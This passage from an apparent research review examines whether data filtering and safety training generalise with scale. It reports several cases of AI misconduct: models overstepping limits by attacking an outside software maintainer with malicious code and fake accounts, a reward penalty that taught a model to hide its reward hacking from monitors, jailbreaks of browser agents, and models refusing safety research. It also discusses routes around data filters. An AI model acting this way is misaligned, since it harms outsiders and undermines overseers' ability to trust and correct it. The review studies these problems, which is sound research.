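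The filtered model then continued training on unfiltered text. It closed half the accuracy gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. The 2.1% figure understates how much data the recovery took, because the filter had already let through about 259,000 tokens of Rust. Counting those, the filtered model had at that point trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy. By the end of the extra training, the filtered model's compile rate was 37%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

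Models also needed less data to learn withheld skills as they made general progress. To learn country capitals, late copies of the 7-billion-parameter model needed 1% to 2% of the data required from scratch. Copies from earlier in training needed 11% to 22%, and the earliest did not learn the capitals within the limits of the experiment. Learning a scrambled list that matched countries with the wrong capitals took 12 times as much data as learning the true one, so the late copies had evidently learned something that helped with the true facts in particular.

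Evaluators cannot tell from a low test score how close a model is to acquiring a skill. Marosi and Antal looked at 207 runs in which the model still scored near the bottom. Test scores predicted which of two models would later need less data only 53% of the time, little better than chance. A measure based on general progress was right 85% of the time.

### Gaps that widen with model size

Two other studies from 2026 seem at first to contradict the idea that progress makes up for missing data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to keep biology text. In one version they dropped whole documents, and in another they replaced only the medical tokens with a blank marker.

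Compute slowdown measures how many times more training compute a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one on the removed subject. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute, the slowdown is 30. The slowdown grew with model size under both methods, reaching about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal in the largest models. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with little or no loss on other subjects apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering.

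The figure of 7,000 is probably less precise than it sounds. Rathi and Radford increased training data in proportion to model size, so their largest model used roughly 900 times as much compute as their smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown implies that the largest token-filtered model was worse at medical text than the smallest unfiltered one, so the exact number seems to come from extending a trend line beyond the models they trained. The effect is still clearly very large.

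Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports a similar trend for a method called GRAM, developed with the company AE Studio. GRAM gives a model a separate group of neurons, or module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology module learns from the text. Developers can later delete the module or keep it for trusted users. With four subjects, they can set up the model from one training run in 16 ways.

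The team tested GRAM at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data at every size, and deletion made a bigger difference in larger models. The tests measured text prediction, not performance on real tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and notes that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

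### Falling behind while still improving

The widening gap is compatible with steady improvement in the filtered model. Suppose that prediction error on the removed subject falls with training compute $C$ as $aC^{-\alpha}$ for unfiltered models and as $bC^{-\beta}$ for filtered ones, with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$. Rathi and Radford found flatter scaling of this kind on medical text. The compute slowdown is then

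$$S(C) = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

If $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$, multiplying the compute by 100 makes the slowdown ten times as large, and the filtered model improves as much as an unfiltered model would with ten times more compute. If $\beta$ is above zero, the filtered model's error keeps falling as compute grows, however large the slowdown becomes.

Both trends appear in smaller models that Marosi and Antal trained without astronomy, Rust or Chinese documents. The table shows how accurately each model predicted terms from the subject removed from its training data.

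| Removed subject | Filtered, 20 million | Unfiltered, 20 million | Filtered, 300 million | Unfiltered, 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 21.7% | 32.4% | 33.4% | 45.9% |
| Rust | 38.8% | 58.9% | 45.3% | 69.9% |
| Chinese | 26.7% | 33.0% | 34.1% | 42.7% |

The filtered models improved with size in every subject, but the gap between their scores and those of the unfiltered models widened in percentage points. As a share of the unfiltered score, the filtered score hardly changed for Rust and Chinese and rose from 67% to 73% for astronomy. On astronomy and Chinese, the filtered models with 300 million parameters narrowly beat the unfiltered models with 20 million, so filtering was roughly equivalent to making the model 15 times smaller. The effect was much stronger for Rust, where even the filtered model with 7 billion parameters, trained with 3% of the Rust text left in, did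 worse than the unfiltered model with 20 million.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found the same combination in models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on protein sequences with and without those from viruses. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, while performance on other proteins stayed about the same. On one test, the correlation between predictions and laboratory results rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, and by 0.071 for the filtered models. The filtered models therefore gained 36% as much from scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%.

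Maiwald and colleagues also found that the models generally did well on a viral family only if it was in their training data, and generalised little from other families. Larger protein models needed a larger share of their original training data to recover the performance they lost to filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share. One likely reason for the difference is that every protein model trained on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

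### Filters aimed at weapons knowledge

Filtering has worked well on written tests of dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, about 140 times as many as Marosi and Antal used for a model of that size. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which came to 8.42% of the main training documents and 9.36% of those in a final stage. A less strict version ran a classifier on the documents flagged in the final stage and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

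Multiple-choice tests measure this knowledge poorly because models can often guess from the options. On the public test of biological weapons knowledge, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also ran a version that scored each answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options, and the filtered models performed at about the level of chance on it. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

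Anthropic's experiment had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless tests did not drop significantly.

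The two results are hard to compare because the teams used different models, filters and tests. The results may differ because one filter was broader. A blocklist that removes more than 8% of all documents must remove a lot of ordinary biology, whereas Chen and colleagues chose a threshold to spare useful science. Neither study compared model sizes, so neither shows whether the remaining knowledge grows with scale.

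Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test results can be a poor guide to its usefulness. Of their six classifiers, one was the most accurate on test documents written by a language model. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones.

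### Why Anthropic preferred other safeguards

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that an attacker would gain little from tricking or stealing a model that knows little about a dangerous subject. But he reported that removing only text directly about these weapons had a fairly small effect on the models' abilities. Broader filtering had mixed results, and he thought making it work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists.

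Wei also expected filtering training data to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering what tools return, but did not find this reassuring enough. It preferred classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, since developers can update these quickly when someone finds a way around them. Wei added that the balance might differ for other threats.

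Kyle O'Brien, who co-led the 6.9-billion-parameter study, welcomed the account but thought the field needed more evidence before drawing a conclusion from it. He asked how much harmless knowledge Anthropic had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, and how thorough its filter was. He also asked whether the company had tried to make up for lost knowledge with extra safe data, and whether its tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks. He wanted to know, too, whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or had partly extrapolated from simpler ones.

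The question about extra data bears directly on the drawback Wei described. In O'Brien's work, replacing the flagged documents with general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He also suggested that a developer could offer a filtered model to nearly everyone and give registered scientists a second version trained on the removed material. Most users would then lose little from a broad filter.

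Wei's claim about narrow filtering fits Chen and colleagues' published figures, which also show a modest effect. His claim is weaker evidence that models rebuild removed knowledge, because he did not compare model sizes or say where the remaining ability came from. The disagreement also depends on who controls the model. Anthropic can check every request to Claude, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot check how people use it, so even a partial filter may be more useful to that developer.

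### Four routes around a filter

A model trained on filtered data can still gain a removed capability in at least four ways: from text the filter missed, by inference from related knowledge, from material in the prompt, or by using tools. Only inference from related knowledge requires the model to transfer what it learned in one field to another, so a rising score on a removed subject does not by itself show that the transfer radius has widened.

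A filter always lets some text through, and capable models can learn from very little. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from English training documents, some of which quoted a few words of French. When they deliberately added errors to their own classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Larger models may also make better use of the text that gets through. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies filtering for quality instead of safety, finds that large enough models can extract useful information even from very noisy data. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering could therefore peak and then decline with scale, although they saw no sign of this up to 1.8 billion parameters. A better classifier or a stricter threshold would reduce the amount of text the filter misses.

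A perfect classifier would not stop a model from inferring withheld knowledge from neighbouring subjects, because the text about those subjects is harmless in itself. The chess models that had never seen a check are a clearer example than the hidden city in *Connecting the Dots*, where the training data still held clues. A developer can respond only by removing the neighbouring subjects as well, which is the drawback that worried Wei. How much a model can infer probably varies a great deal between subjects. The chess models could draw on many related positions, whereas the protein models gained little from other protein families.

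Filtering data limits what a model knows from training, but not what it can read in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. Their filtered models did well, as expected, because they had lost knowledge of biology but not the ability to read. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, prevented this. Scale and reasoning effort are likely to make it easier to get around a filter by putting information in the prompt, because a more capable model needs less explanation to use unfamiliar material. GPT-5.4, for instance, could solve analogies in a scrambled alphabet that it had just been given.

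A model with a search engine can find the missing material itself, so the user does not need to know what to ask for. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people can use a search engine too, so the model may add little. That argument gets weaker as models become better than their users at finding, understanding and combining sources. Restricting the tools would help only if the developer controls how people run the model. Filtering could still help with monitoring. Rathi and Radford expect that a model without the relevant knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length before answering, which would give a monitoring system more to detect.

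## Whether safety training carries over to unfamiliar situations

A wider transfer radius could also make models safer. A model that applies its training to unfamiliar cases might refuse a dangerous request in a format that its safety training never covered, or stay honest in a long task after learning honesty in conversation. This would be less reassuring if its capabilities transferred even further than its safety training. Researchers disagree about whether a model's capabilities or its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) generalises further.

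### The case for capabilities

Soares (2022) argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities generalise further than alignment. His first premise is that models can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully from very different training tasks. These lessons have a simple underlying structure, much as a few laws of arithmetic cover every sum about bags of apples, so a model that has learned them can succeed in fields it never trained on.

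Soares then argues that nothing comparable holds for goals. A clear thinker can pursue almost any goal, so learning to think better does not make a model more likely to adopt the goals its developers intended. It may even make the model less likely to adopt them, because a system can achieve almost any goal better if nobody shuts it down. He therefore expects that training a model to accept shutdown will fail once the model reasons well enough.

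Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire, not a wish for descendants. Those drives worked well for producing descendants until people became clever enough to invent contraception. Soares predicts a similar failure, which he calls a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities first extend far beyond its training.

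Critics reply that evolution is too unlike AI training to support this prediction. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, largely agrees and offers a different comparison. It imagines a designer who gives humans their drives, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago and returns today. People have since created options that didn't exist in her tests, such as ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control, and drives that once produced the behaviour she wanted no longer do.

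But the designer never checked on her creations, whereas developers can watch a model, correct it and retrain it. Soares grants that people can foresee problems that natural selection could not, though he doubts current proposals are good enough. The comparison is most worrying for systems that work for long periods without supervision and come up with options their developers have not considered.

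### The case for alignment

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, starts from the premise that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are often a small addition to a large network. Millidge takes this as a sign that values are easy for a model to learn once it understands the world. People also discuss their values constantly, so the training data contain many examples.

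He adds that uncertainty about values is easier to handle than uncertainty about methods. A model unsure whether an outcome would be good can assume it would be bad and hold back, but no such rule helps a model that does not know how to build something. The review gives the example of a devastating plague, which most people could not create but firmly oppose. In the same way, a model could learn values that cover actions it cannot yet perform.

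The main reply is that a model can know what people value without acting on it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that confusion about what supervisors want is not the main obstacle. It holds that training's bias towards simple solutions helps competent behaviour carry over more than it helps aligned behaviour. Millidge does not think the problem is solved. He says he does not fully understand how to instil values in a model, and warns that a model could learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

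Soares expected models to answer moral questions well and does not count this as evidence against his view. That makes the view hard to test before the sharp left turn happens, which he admits is inconvenient.

The two essays conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and both could be partly right. Most of Millidge's reasons concern whether a model can recognise that an action is bad, while Soares asks whether it will act on what it recognises. A model could identify bad actions in settings far from its training and still take them, so a test that only asks a model for its opinion cannot settle the dispute.

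### Refusals and resistance to attack

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early account of safety training falling behind capabilities. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may understand harmful requests in forms it has not learned to refuse. GPT-4, for example, answered some harmful requests in a common text encoding that it would have refused in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 often could not understand encoded requests, so the gap opened only as models became more capable. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not close it.

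Later work found a similar gap between conversation and action. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2024) found that models given control of a web browser often carried out harmful requests that they refused as chatbots. When people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. These models are now old, and the rewording accounts for part of those figures. Still, the subject of a request hardly changes when a model gets a browser, so the refusals failed to carry over to a situation that seems only slightly different on the surface.

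Developers can also use adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks that have fooled it. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied how the effect of this training depends on model size, mainly in models that classify text. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool without the training. When trained this way, they needed fewer examples than smaller models to learn to resist attacks, but the training used more computing power.

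Larger models therefore seem to learn safe behavior more easily, but they still have to be trained in it. Learning from fewer examples also does not mean that a model will apply them more widely. A large model might quickly learn to resist one kind of attack and remain just as vulnerable to an unfamiliar one.

### Training on principles and realistic situations

Developers cannot collect examples of every format and setting, so some teach the reasons behind a rule. The experiments on people provide some precedent, since stating the principle improved transfer when participants also had two stories to compare.

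OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used it to train two models not to act covertly, such as by secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. They tested the models in settings unlike those in training, including agent tasks.

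| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 3.4% |

This is good evidence that a lesson about principles can carry over to new tasks. The proportional drop was almost the same in the smaller model, o4-mini, so there is no sign here that larger models carry the lesson further. But the comparison can't rule that out, because it covers only two models, which may also differ in other ways. The training also made the models more likely to notice that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

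In a more recent OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tried to instil good conduct through practice. They built a dataset of realistic situations in health, law, engineering and other fields. Each situation tested whether a model would keep a good trait, such as concern for human welfare, under pressure, ambiguity or competing incentives. They mixed a small amount of this data into much broader training data.

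According to OpenAI, the resulting model was more truthful, more transparent and more open to correction. It also improved on dozens of separate evaluations of deception, harmful advice and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded to score well). This is roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment, because a little good data improved behaviour in many areas.

Gains on so many separate evaluations are stronger evidence of transfer than gains on new questions from the same dataset. But a model could improve on many evaluations at once by getting better at recognising when its conduct is being tested. The study also trains on situations, so it does not show whether stating reasons works better than giving examples.

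Models can also apply safety training too broadly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models as coding assistants and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. But two of the models frequently refused to help with that research, which is a problem for developers who rely on models to make AI safer.

### A penalty that taught silence

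Training can also teach a model to avoid mentioning bad behaviour without teaching it to avoid the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, and gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

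Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

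Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, matching the 26% rise. The number it took silently would then have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Anyone who judged progress by the wording of the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though it was taking more shortcuts.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning. The model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty made it stop mentioning them in the original run. This does not show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since other rewards in the penalized run may have encouraged shortcuts. That run was also small and not part of any production model, so it gives no evidence about the effect of scale.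 But training the model not to describe shortcuts did not carry over to taking them, even though both happened in the same task.

### Calling an attack harmful and continuing it

The clearest recent case of a model recognising a rule but not following it comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

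AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error had left the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI had also seen no clear need to tell models with alignment training not to manipulate people, in effect assuming that the training would carry over.

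Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, later replayed the incident with simulated tools. In long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was using the real internet. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

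The number of clarifications made no difference to how often Mythos 5 continued the attack, and it continued in every run with all 16 clarifications. But when the researchers stopped the task and questioned it, about four clarifications were enough for it to say, more than half the time, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that explicitly told Mythos 5 not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 runs, which they find concerning. The instruction stopped it in the other 22, whereas 16 facts about the target had made no difference. Mythos 5 could usually follow a specific prohibition, but it failed to work out from the facts that a general rule against harming outsiders applied.

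This resembles the radiation experiments, in which most people used the fortress story only after a hint. A direct question about harm may work as a hint too, prompting the model to consider a rule it would not otherwise have applied. If so, its answers to such questions will overstate how widely its safety training applies in practice.

### Why recognition did not lead to restraint

The written reasoning suggests several failures. Among the models that continued the attack, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the rest, the model may never have considered such harm.

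In other runs, Mythos 5 considered whether the maintainer was a real person and reached the wrong answer. It often argued that the maintainer must be an AI system because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as a run went on, even when its summary included all 16 clarifications.

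So recognising a rule and acting on it are less distinct than the interviews suggest. The model could identify the harm when asked about it, but no longer did so once it had a task to finish.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They also suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model complete its task. Adding long tasks to the safety training might fix the first problem, but it might do little about the second if another part of training keeps rewarding convenient conclusions. The bias in the invalid arguments fits the second explanation better, but the evidence for both is indirect because the researchers did not have detailed information about how the model was trained.

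Other models showed the same inconsistency. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued attacks that they said would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

### Ability, restraint and awareness of the test

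Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks with various outside targets. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task and, when it did not, the main explanation in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
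| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, so its score is weak evidence that it was following a rule. A more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead, which may help explain why attempts became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. If so, the reach of safety training need not have shrunk, because greater ability would have exposed a limit that was already there. Opus 4.8's attempt rate may also be too low, since it ran out of room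 for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

Anthropic's later models do not follow the upward pattern. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in 0.3% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5, so more capable models do not necessarily attack more often. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs, and identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

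In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, which was true in this evaluation. It might behave differently towards a target it believed was real, although its attacks broke the task's stated limits either way. Both kinds of awareness could grow as models improve. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its safety training would appear to transfer much more widely than it really does.

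## Forecasting when safety measures would fail

If the transfer radius widens with scale, it might seem possible to extend the trend and forecast when a given safety measure will stop working. That inference needs five premises:

1. As models grow, relations they have learned carry over to cases that look less like the training data.
2. This is true of the particular relations and cases that the safety measure depends on.
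3. The measure does not itself gain enough strength from scale to compensate.
4. What carries over is accurate enough, or happens often enough, to cause harm.
5. Developers will train models of the necessary scale, at a rate that forecasters can estimate.

Analogy tests can provide evidence about premise 1 if they compare several model sizes at several surface distances. They provide almost no evidence about premise 2, which requires experiments on the measure itself, such as filtering a subject out of the training data. Testing premise 3 requires comparing models with and without the measure at several sizes. Testing premise 4 requires realistic tasks, because a model can get better at predicting text about a subject without being able to help anyone do harm. Premise 5 depends on industry trends, not on analogy. A forecaster could therefore be certain that transfer broadens and still not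 know when a filter will fail.

### Three kinds of failure

A filter fails when a model infers the knowledge that developers removed. A wider absolute radius makes this more likely. Premise 3 is the doubtful one here, because filtering has so far set larger models back further relative to unfiltered ones, even though the filtered models still improved with scale.

Narrow training can fail because a model applies the lesson too broadly, as in emergent misalignment. Broader transfer would make this more likely, but the problem could also get worse even if transfer didn't broaden, because larger models might learn the narrow lesson more thoroughly. There is no natural date to forecast for this failure, since it can happen in any fine-tuning run, and the data, learning rate and stopping point can matter more than the size of the model. A useful forecast would give the probability of a side effect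 for a particular model and training run.

Narrow training can also fail because a safety lesson spreads too little. Wider transfer may help, but it has to grow enough to match the growth in the model's abilities. Suppose that, on some scale of distance, a model's abilities reach 4 and its safety training reaches 3, and that in a larger model they reach 8 and 6. The safety training reaches twice as far, but the range of cases in which the model is capable and unrestrained has also doubled, from 1 to 2. Wider transfer would also do little for a model that can recognise harm and acts anyway, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it continued an attack that it called harmful under questioning.

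Only for filtering has anyone measured enough to attempt a calculation in years.

### How long a filter might hold

Let $C^*$ be the training compute at which an unfiltered model first reaches a dangerous level of skill. A filtered model with a compute slowdown of $S$ needs $S$ times as much. If effective compute (training compute adjusted for gains in efficiency) grows $g$-fold a year, the filter delays the skill by

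$$T = \frac{\log S}{\log g}$$

years. In the largest models that Rathi and Radford trained, the slowdown was about 30 for removing whole documents and over 7,000 for removing individual tokens. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, those figures give delays of 1.5 and 3.8 years. If it grows fourfold, they give 2.5 and 6.4 years. Because of the logarithms, a filter that is more than 200 times as strong by this measure lasts only about 2.6 times as long.

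The formula assumes a constant slowdown, but Rathi and Radford found that it grew with scale. If $S$ grows in proportion to $C^{\gamma}$, the filter keeps getting stronger while the model catches up, and the delay becomes

$$T = \frac{\log S_0}{(1-\gamma)\log g}$$

where $S_0$ is the slowdown at $C^*$. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, every delay doubles. With $\gamma$ at 1 or more, the filtered model never catches up. If the slowdown shrinks with scale, $\gamma$ is negative and the delay gets shorter.

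| Slowdown at $C^*$ | Growth in effective compute | Slowdown shrinks ($\gamma$ = −0.5) | Constant slowdown | Slowdown grows ($\gamma$ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10-fold a year | 1.0 years | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 30 | 4-fold a year | 1.6 years | 2.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 7,000 | 10-fold a year | 2.6 years | 3.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 7,000 | 4-fold a year | 4.3 years | 6.4 years | 12.8 years |

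For document filtering, the experiment allows an average $\gamma$ of at most about 0.5. The largest model used roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so a $\gamma$ of 0.5 would multiply the slowdown by $900^{0.5} = 30$ between them. The slowdown would then have had to start at 1, which means no effect. The same reasoning gives no ceiling for token removal, because its slowdown of 7,000 is more than 900. Nobody has reported a slowdown that shrinks with scale, though Rathi and Radford warn that one is possible.

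The delay starts when an unfiltered model reaches the dangerous level, regardless of when the developer releases the filtered model. If unfiltered models reached that level two years ago, a filter with a 1.5-year delay no longer works on a new frontier model.

### Why these figures do not give a date

The slowdowns come from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Applying them to a leading model means extending the trend over a far wider range of compute than the experiment covered, and the table shows how much the forecast depends on whether the trend continues.

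Medicine is also a stand-in for dangerous capabilities. Rathi and Radford chose it because they could not afford to train models large enough to show any. How well a model can reconstruct a missing subject depends on the rest of its training data, and that may be quite different for medicine and weapons. The chess and chemistry skills that Marosi and Antal withheld differed greatly in this respect.

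Rathi and Radford calculated the slowdown from text loss, the error in predicting medical articles, because their smaller models, even unfiltered, were too weak for the exam questions to give any signal. They also tested the largest models on consumers' medical questions. Token filtering made the answers about ten times less correct, and document filtering had a milder effect. The filters therefore also worked on a more realistic task, but results from one model size cannot show how the effect changes with scale. A dangerous task may depend on a few difficult steps that barely affect average loss, in which case the delay for that task could be much longer or shorter than the delay calculated from text loss.

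The growth rate $g$ is uncertain too, and it may not be a single number. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many efficiency improvements help more in larger training runs. In his invented example, one technique saves a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run with 100,000 times the compute. For a filtered model, $g$ can also depend on where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model design 3.7-fold. A filtered model gets the full benefit of better design, but it may miss some of the benefit of better data if part of the improvement is in the subject that the filter removes. Its $g$ for that subject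 would then be lower than the industry's.

All of this assumes that nobody gives the model the missing material. Someone who has the model's weights can fine-tune it on the removed subject, and Marosi and Antal recount that Rathi and Radford restored medical performance with less than 0.2% of the original amount of training text. Restoring a skill is still harder if it was filtered out of the training data than if it was removed after training. Chess models never trained on check needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn it as models that had learned it and then lost it.

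Tools can end the delay without further training by letting a model look up what it doesn't know, which the formula doesn't account for. If scaling alone would take 3.8 years to restore a skill, but models could find, understand and combine the relevant sources after one year, the filter would delay the skill by only one year. No published study appears to measure how much of the delay remains once a model has tools. For a model with internet access, that is probably the most important missing number.

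### A threshold or a slope

Forecasts about narrow lessons that models generalize too broadly have a different problem. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment after training on insecure code correlated with model size across 13 models and appeared consistently only in those above 200 billion parameters. They took the latter finding to suggest a capacity threshold. The correlation doesn't show whether misalignment increases steadily with size or jumps at a threshold, because either pattern would produce it.

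The table compares three simple models of the published results. The gap is again the difference in alignment score between a model's secure and insecure versions.

| Assumed relation between size and gap | Variation explained | Predicted gap at 150 billion parameters | Predicted gap at 2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62% | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Single step at 200 billion | 62% | 0.2 | 2.3 |
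| Same increase for every tenfold rise in size | 57% | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The straight line and the step fit equally well, but their predictions for a model with 2 trillion parameters differ by a factor of four. This comparison slightly favors the step, because Schreiber and Goldstein chose its position after seeing the results. Its position is also imprecise, because they tested no models between 120 billion parameters and GPT-4o's estimated 200 billion.

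The apparent threshold arises partly because the researchers counted an effect as consistent only if it was statistically significant with both random seeds. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a larger average gap (1.5 points) than Qwen3 235B (1.1 points), but it didn't qualify because only one of its two results was significant. A gradual trend can look like a threshold if researchers count only the effects that are large and steady enough to detect.

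Random variation between training runs makes this worse. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, a 2026 paper, fine-tuned small models of two sizes on invented facts and tested whether they could combine two facts learned separately. It used several copies of each size, identical except for the random seed used in pretraining. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the copies with 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% across those with 410 million. A researcher with only one copy of each size could have found that accuracy more than doubled with size or that it fell slightly.

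Researchers can find a real threshold if they vary one thing in small steps. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents each task as a direction in space and trains transformers only on directions within a certain angle. As the angle widened, the models changed abruptly from handling only the kinds of task they had trained on to handling every kind, well before training covered every direction. That threshold was in the variety of the training data, but the same approach would work for model size. Researchers would need models of several sizes from one family, on both sides of the suspected threshold, with several seeds at each size, all trained until they had learned the narrow task equally well.

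### Parameters, compute, loss or date

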